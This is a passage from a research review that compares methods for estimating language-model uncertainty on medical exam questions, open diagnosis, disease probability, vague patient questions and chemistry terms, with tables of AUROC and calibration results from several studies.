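Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a less favourable conclusion about token probabilities. They gave 1,810 multiple-choice questions to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote a longer answer and put its chosen letter in brackets. They compared average token probability, G-NLL, the confidence each model stated when given a second prompt, and semantic entropy over ten samples. Semantic entropy performed best overall, while G-NLL did poorly at both ranking and calibration.

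The two studies are compatible because they took probabilities from different text. Testoni and Calixto computed G-NLL over the whole answer but semantic entropy from only the chosen letters. In a long answer, the explanation's tokens can affect G-NLL more than the model's uncertainty about the letter does. They did not test the letter's probability alone, so their results do not show that multiple-choice questions require ten samples.

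The sampling procedure may also have improved semantic entropy's results. The researchers shuffled the options before each sample, so a model that picks the first option when uncertain would give different answers across samples. This raises the entropy and exposes guessing that can't be detected from a single run.

These are the results for semantic entropy on seven of the models, at a sampling temperature of 1:

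| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B | 67% | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 70% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Llama 3.2 3B got most questions wrong, yet semantic entropy ranked its answers as well as those of a model more than twenty times its size. At the lower temperature of the main tests, Llama 3.2 3B had the highest AUROC of the ten models. The two models with extra medical training, Bio-Medical-Llama and OpenBioLLM, had no clear advantage over general models of the same size. Testoni and Calixto also ran semantic entropy on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. These models were accurate and well calibrated, but their AUROCs were sometimes lower than those of smaller open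 models.

Testoni and Calixto estimated the uncertainty of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 70B and s1.1 32B, from their written reasoning. They counted the tokens, the self-directed questions, and the uses of the word "Wait", then fitted a linear model to these three counts on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The method performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one response per question. Longer reasoning went with more errors on both models. The word "Wait" predicted errors on DeepSeek-R1 but correct answers on s1.1, so the weights would not transfer from one model to the other. The method helped little on s1.1 in the less common specialties.

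### Differences between specialties

*Mind the Gap* covers eleven specialties and six question types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. The quality of the uncertainty scores varied with both. In pediatrics, for example, DeepSeek-R1 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated. OpenBioLLM was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, at 72%, but its uncertainty scores on them were the worst calibrated and the worst at ranking answers.

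Many of these differences are uncertain. Each of the six common specialties has only 145 questions, and Llama 3.1 70B got about 22 of the pediatrics questions wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of a few hundredths between two specialties could be due to chance.

All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on the four-option questions in speech-language pathology, barely above guessing, although several got about 90% right in clinical psychology. Scores this uniformly low might mean that the models lack the knowledge, but they could also come from errors in the answer key, which would make a good uncertainty score look bad.

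Testoni and Calixto also built prediction sets from 20 sampled answers to questions in the common specialties, aiming to include the right option 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 70B's sets included it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. Llama 3.1 70B's sets included it only 85.5% of the time and averaged 1.08 options, even though semantic entropy worked well on that model. The two methods probably performed differently because a set built from samples can't contain an option that the model never chose. Whenever all 20 samples give the same wrong answer, the set leaves out the right option, but semantic entropy can still rank most answers well despite a few such mistakes.

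### When the samples agree on a mistake

Testoni and Calixto note that an earlier study of diagnosis and treatment questions also favoured agreement between samples, though it found its calibration imperfect. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem with the same kind of score. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 52% and 50%.

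The researchers ran each model 15 times per question and measured agreement between the runs. Even the best models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered 9 correctly in at least 11 runs, 8 in at most 4 runs, and only 3 in 5 to 10 runs.

The questions explain part of this, since a misleading cue can produce the same error every time. The sampling method probably explains some of it too. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. At zero temperature, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3 will always choose the first. Unanimous runs therefore show only that the answer is stable when the age changes slightly, whereas ordinary random sampling would have shown the model's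 uncertainty.

The results also depend on the measure used. Kim and colleagues assessed calibration with the Brier score. If every run agrees on every question, confidence is always 1 and the Brier score equals the error rate, so harder questions give a worse score. Agreement can be overconfident in this sense and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The formula for turning samples into a confidence affects calibration, because two formulas can give different confidences for the same samples, and at most one can match how often such answers are right. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of whether mentions of patients' sexual orientation and religion distort models' answers, uses 1 − H/log 4, where H is the entropy of the sampled answers. If seven of ten samples pick one option and the other three options get one sample each, this confidence is 0.32, while the share of samples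 that pick the most common option is 0.70.

Prompting can also raise agreement. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models used written descriptions to infer where in the brain a patient's epileptic seizures began. Compared with a plain prompt, worked examples with an expert's reasoning raised an entropy-based measure of confidence by 21%, and a method that combines several runs raised it by 35%, but high-confidence answers could still be wrong.

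### Open diagnosis as information accumulates

Exam questions usually include the details needed to choose an answer, but a patient in a consultation may mention an important symptom late or not at all. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, simulated this by showing the model 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the information about each case. At each stage, the model gave a diagnosis without a list of options. They tested 27 uncertainty scores on Llama 3.1 and, on GPT-4.1, the 11 that need only text. They used 171 cases from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), 231 from MediTOD (dialogues between doctors and patients) and 181 from MedQA.

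These are the AUROCs of the methods they selected as the best of each kind:

| Model and dataset | Token probabilities | Agreement between samples | Self-assessment | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
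| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence was the best of the existing methods on both sets of dialogues and the worst on MedQA. Token entropy on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA and 0.50 on DDXPlus. The results may differ because exam writers include details that point to one answer, so doubt on MedQA mostly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, while doubt in the dialogues can also reflect missing information.

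Ren and colleagues illustrate the weakness of token probabilities with an incorrect diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity". The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but almost certain of the four that completed the name, so the average probability was 0.754. Sequence probability avoids this averaging, but none of the 27 methods uses it for a single answer. The score they call "Maximum Sequence Probability" is the highest probability of any one token, which can be close to 1 even when the diagnosis is a guess. The experiment therefore does not show how well plain sequence probability works for open diagnosis.

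Agreement between samples has a different weakness, since samples can agree even when several answers are plausible. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model may name flu in every sample if flu was the most common diagnosis in its training data.

MedConf, the researchers' own method, checks the diagnosis against medical references. It has four steps:

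1. Retrieve 15 passages about the proposed diagnosis.
2. Have the model turn them into a list of expected symptoms, with the importance of each.
3. Mark each symptom as supported by the patient's information, contradicted by it or missing from it.
4. Have the model give a confidence from 0 to 100 based on these marks.

MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six combinations, though its lead on MedQA was only 0.02 to 0.03. The paper reports MedConf's AUROC on DDXPlus with Llama 3.1 inconsistently, as 0.722 in one comparison and 0.772 in another.

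Ren and colleagues also measured whether average confidence rises with average accuracy as the model receives more information. On MediTOD, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, but an AUROC of only 0.63. The correlation is calculated from six points, one per stage, and both averages rise over the stages. A model could get a high correlation by stating higher confidence in longer dialogues, even if its confidence didn't distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

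In a further test, a simulated doctor kept asking a virtual patient questions until its confidence passed a threshold:

| Score | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Share of matching samples | 18.0 | 30% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |

Consultations ended too early when average token probability was used to decide when to stop. A higher threshold might have fixed this, so the test compares particular thresholds as well as scores. MedConf's advantage over the share of matching samples is more informative than its advantage over average token probability, because consultations using the first two methods were about equally long.

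### The probability that a patient has a disease

Before ordering a test, doctors often need the probability that a patient has a disease, which is different from the probability that a model's answer is correct. If 11% of patients have heart failure and a model outputs "no" for every patient, it is right 89% of the time. A confidence of 0.89 in each answer would be well calibrated but would not show which patients are at higher risk.

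Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether models can estimate the probability that a patient has a disease. They converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text. Physicians had reviewed the patients' charts and found sepsis in 43%, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B estimated the probability of each condition, either through the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" options or as a stated percentage.

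Token probabilities and stated percentages separated patients with a condition from those without it about as well as chance, with mean AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. A conventional classifier trained on the original measurements did better on all three conditions. A classifier trained on the language models' activations did almost as well as the conventional one on sepsis, so the activations contained useful information that was missing from the models' answers. However, both classifiers were trained on labelled patient data, while the language models were given no examples.

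A low ECE can be misleading. The token probabilities were always between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. Their ECE for sepsis was 0.07, slightly better than the conventional classifier's 0.09, but only because 43% of patients had sepsis, which is not far from 0.33. For heart failure, which was much rarer, the ECE was 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama. Llama's stated percentages for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, which fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the prompt. Such a large change suggests the percentages depended more on the prompt than on the patient.

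Models also rarely recognize when a hospital record leaves a diagnosis uncertain, according to *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*. The best untuned model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, had an accuracy of 0.057 at this task. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the tested models to between 0.59 and 0.66.

### Vague questions from patients

Patients may leave out details that a doctor needs, as in "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can detect such questions before the model answers. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions by removing details, using vaguer terms or adding mild contradictions. They then measured how well each score separated the rewritten versions from the originals on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

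One test measured how well uncertainty methods detect vague questions. Scores based on token probabilities, attention or repeated samples had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56, averaged over the models and three datasets. A method that asks the model directly reached 0.63, and a linear probe on the activations reached 0.98. The standard scores may still detect wrong answers, which this test didn't measure.

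The probe's near-perfect result may overstate its value. A model rewrote questions to produce every vague example, so the probe could have learned to recognize that model's style or the shorter length of questions with missing details. The probe also did well on datasets it had not seen in training, but these contained the same kind of rewriting. A test on vague questions written by patients would show whether the probe detects vagueness itself.

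Liu and colleagues also took each question that the probe flagged and replaced it with the clear original, as if the patient had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. However, all the questions in this test were vague, so a system that always asked for details would probably have done at least as well. Real patients might also be unable to supply everything in the original question.

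### Specialist terms in chemistry

Chemistry has a related problem with technical names. *ChemAU* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for the number of moles in 80 grams of "Yellow Prussiate of Potash" and wrongly identified the compound as potassium ferricyanide. The score for that name rose from 0.72 in the first reasoning step to 0.81 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Once the model had written the wrong name, it became increasingly likely to repeat it, so the last step looked the safest.

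Their method therefore adds a penalty to earlier steps. For step i of L steps:

uncertainty = (highest −log p of any token in the step) + α × (L − i)

With an α of 0.1, for example, the penalty in a three-step solution adds 0.2 to the first step's score, 0.1 to the second's and nothing to the third's. If a step's score exceeds the threshold, a small model trained on chemistry checks the step, and the main model continues from the corrected fact. The penalty makes the system check early steps more strictly, because a wrong formula there would carry through the rest of the calculation. It would not help with an error that first appears in the last step.

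### Do the general rankings hold?

The probability of the chosen letter predicts errors on multiple-choice medical exams, much as it did on MMLU. The evidence is weaker for open diagnosis, and the methods rank differently. DegMat and EigV did well on general trivia, but a simple comparison of sentence embeddings was the best consistency score in four of the six combinations that Ren and colleagues tested.

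Studies of clinical documents are harder to compare with the general benchmarks. *Reverse Probing* (2026) applies eight general methods to existing clinical summaries. The researchers had to adapt the methods because the tested model did not write these summaries. For semantic entropy, they had the model explain each sentence ten times and compared the explanations. This score measures how consistently the model interprets a sentence, which may differ from whether the sentence is true.

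None of these medical comparisons measured whether an uncertainty score changes a clinician's decisions. Ren and colleagues plan trials with healthcare professionals, and Testoni and Calixto want clinicians to review the questions that models flag as uncertain. AUROC cannot replace tests with clinicians. A score adds little if it flags only answers that a doctor would have doubted anyway, and it could do harm if doctors stopped checking the rest, since about one in fifty of GPT-4o's most confident exam answers was wrong.
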